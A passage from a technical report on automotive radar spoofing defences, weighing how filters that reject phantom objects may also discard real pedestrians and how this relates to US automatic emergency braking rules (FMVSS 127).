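| Cell average | 69% | 1.6 |
| Ordered statistic | 78% | 2.4 |
| Smallest-of | 80% | 4.3 |

These results are for a drone within 25 m and frames of 512 chirps. Marjanovic and Yaldız chose the best settings for each method by a score that favours finding the drone, so the settings differ between methods. Lowering the greatest-of detector's threshold factor from 40 to 20, with everything else unchanged, raised its detection rate from 52% to 61% and quadrupled its false detections. A lower threshold thus gives weak targets a better chance of detection, but it also passes more noise to the later checks, which may then need narrower gates.

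Distance mattered more than any of these settings. On a separate validation flight, the greatest-of detector with a threshold factor of 20 found the drone in 71% of frames up to 25 m, 35% between 25 and 50 m, 4% between 50 and 75 m, and none beyond that. At a detection rate of 35%, only about 13% of four-frame sets would contain the three detections that a common confirmation rule requires. The distances measured for a drone don't carry over to pedestrians, but a single average would obscure such a steep decline.

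Filters for stationary background can also remove real objects. Marjanovic and Yaldız subtracted the average signal over all chirps to suppress buildings and trees. They suggest that this also weakened the echo from a hovering drone. A roadside radar that did the same could miss a person standing still at the kerb.

### Missing figures by class and distance

None of the radar spoofing defenses discussed in the preceding sections publishes a false rejection rate for each class of road user or each distance. The closest results are these:

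| Method | Result for genuine targets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random rising and falling chirps | No false alarms in 1,000 frames with a car ahead | Pedestrians, cyclists and other distances |
| SCR | Scores by SNR in simulation, and for a corner reflector in a driving test | Rejection rates for road users |
| Detector by Chou and colleagues | 0.42% of legitimate samples rejected | Anything other than a vehicle moving at 10 m/s |
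| Clutter networks by Kopp and colleagues | 6–9% of moving-object detections mislabelled | Differences between classes and distances |

The clutter networks would be the easiest to evaluate properly, although they aren't a spoofing defense. RadarScenes already labels moving objects by class and gives the position of every detection, so splitting the errors by class and distance would require no new recordings.

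The main obstacle for the spoofing defenses is the amount of data. If a check rejects none of 300 independent pedestrian tracks, its false rejection rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tracks for each class or distance band. The 1,000 frames of one car provide far less evidence than this, because successive frames are hardly independent.

### Choices after a failed check

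When an object fails a check, the software can, instead of deleting it, keep it with lower confidence, verify it with another sensor or slow the car down.

| Response | If the object is real | If it is a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The car loses the radar's warning | The car doesn't brake |
| Lower its confidence | The car brakes later | The phantom has to persist for longer |
| Ask another sensor | The car brakes if that sensor detects the object | The car ignores it if that sensor had a clear view |
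| Slow down | The car needs less distance to stop | The car slows needlessly |

Missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing. If $C_m$ is the harm from a missed pedestrian and $C_b$ the harm from needless braking, the car should brake if the probability that the object is real exceeds

$$\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_m}$$

If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful, this threshold is about 0.1%. With the error rates from Chou and colleagues, the probability that a rejected object is real would fall below the threshold only if attacks made up more than 80% of the input. Deleting an object because it failed one check is therefore very hard to justify.

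By the same argument, a car should brake for almost anything, including clutter, which produces hundreds of false detections per second. Needless braking is also dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. The argument therefore makes sense only for confirmed objects in the car's path, after the tracker has removed most of the noise.

**Lowering the confidence** works best if the reduction depends on the SNR, because a failed check is substantial evidence against a strong detection but almost none against a weak one. In the gate example, a strong phantom with a mismatch of 1.1 m/s is about 350 times as likely to fail the 0.73 m/s gate as a strong genuine object, while a faint phantom is only 2.6 times as likely to fail as a faint genuine object. If the initial odds of an attack are one in 100,000, an attack becomes more likely than not after two independent failures for a strong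 detection and after 13 for a faint one.

Another sensor helps most when it fails under different conditions from the radar. Suppose the fixed gate rejects 28% of faint pedestrians, and a camera misses 5% of them by day and 40% at night. If the failures are independent, deleting only the objects that fail both tests loses 1.4% of these pedestrians by day and 11% at night. The real loss may be higher, because some pedestrians, such as one behind a parked van, are hard for both sensors to detect. A camera miss should count against a radar detection only if the camera had a clear view of that location.

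**Slowing down** gives the other sensors time without the full risk of an emergency stop. A car at 15 m/s that needs one second to decide whether a target is real, then brakes at 8 m/s², travels 29.1 m before stopping if it keeps its speed during that second, but 24.6 m if it slows at 2 m/s². With a pedestrian 26 m ahead, the car that slows stops in time, while the other hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h. An attacker can exploit this response to make cars slow down, but that is much less dangerous than causing emergency stops.

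If an object in the car's path gives a weak radar return, the car should probably keep the track, slow gently and consult its other sensors. Deleting the track is safer when the return is strong but repeatedly fails accurate checks, and another sensor has a clear view of an empty road.

### What US braking rules require

US rules for automatic emergency braking penalize both missed pedestrians and needless braking. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the system must work for pedestrians at speeds above 10 and below 73 km/h. In the tests, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching an adult or child mannequin. The standard includes tests in daylight and in near-total darkness (no more than 0.2 lux).

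In the false-activation tests, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that manual braking would produce. Gentle slowing at 2 m/s², or about 0.2 g, would stay below that limit. One of the test objects is a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. A filter that removes false objects could help a car pass these tests, but if it also removes pedestrians with weak radar returns, the car may hit the pedestrian mannequin.

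A car travelling at just under 73 km/h needs about 26 m to stop at 8 m/s², and every half second that a filter takes to confirm a pedestrian adds 10 m. The tests take place on dry roads without rain or fog, so they don't cover all the conditions in which filters lose weak targets. Nothing may stand within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path except the objects that a test specifies. A filter could therefore pass and still discard pedestrians beside a guard rail or in heavy traffic.

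None of the requirements mentions spoofing, but a system that adjusts its own performance so that it no longer meets the braking requirements must notify the driver. A car that switched off pedestrian braking because it suspected an attack would therefore apparently have to warn the driver.

As written, the standard will be mandatory for most new cars and light trucks built from September 2029, but NHTSA, the US road safety agency, proposed on November 24, 2026 to postpone this to September 2031. The agency reports in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) quotes a road safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

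Many cars already brake automatically, whatever happens to the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to equip nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) with the technology. Alongside its proposal, NHTSA has asked the public and industry for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Manufacturers could also report how often their filters wrongly reject pedestrians, since a filter may reduce needless braking by discarding them.
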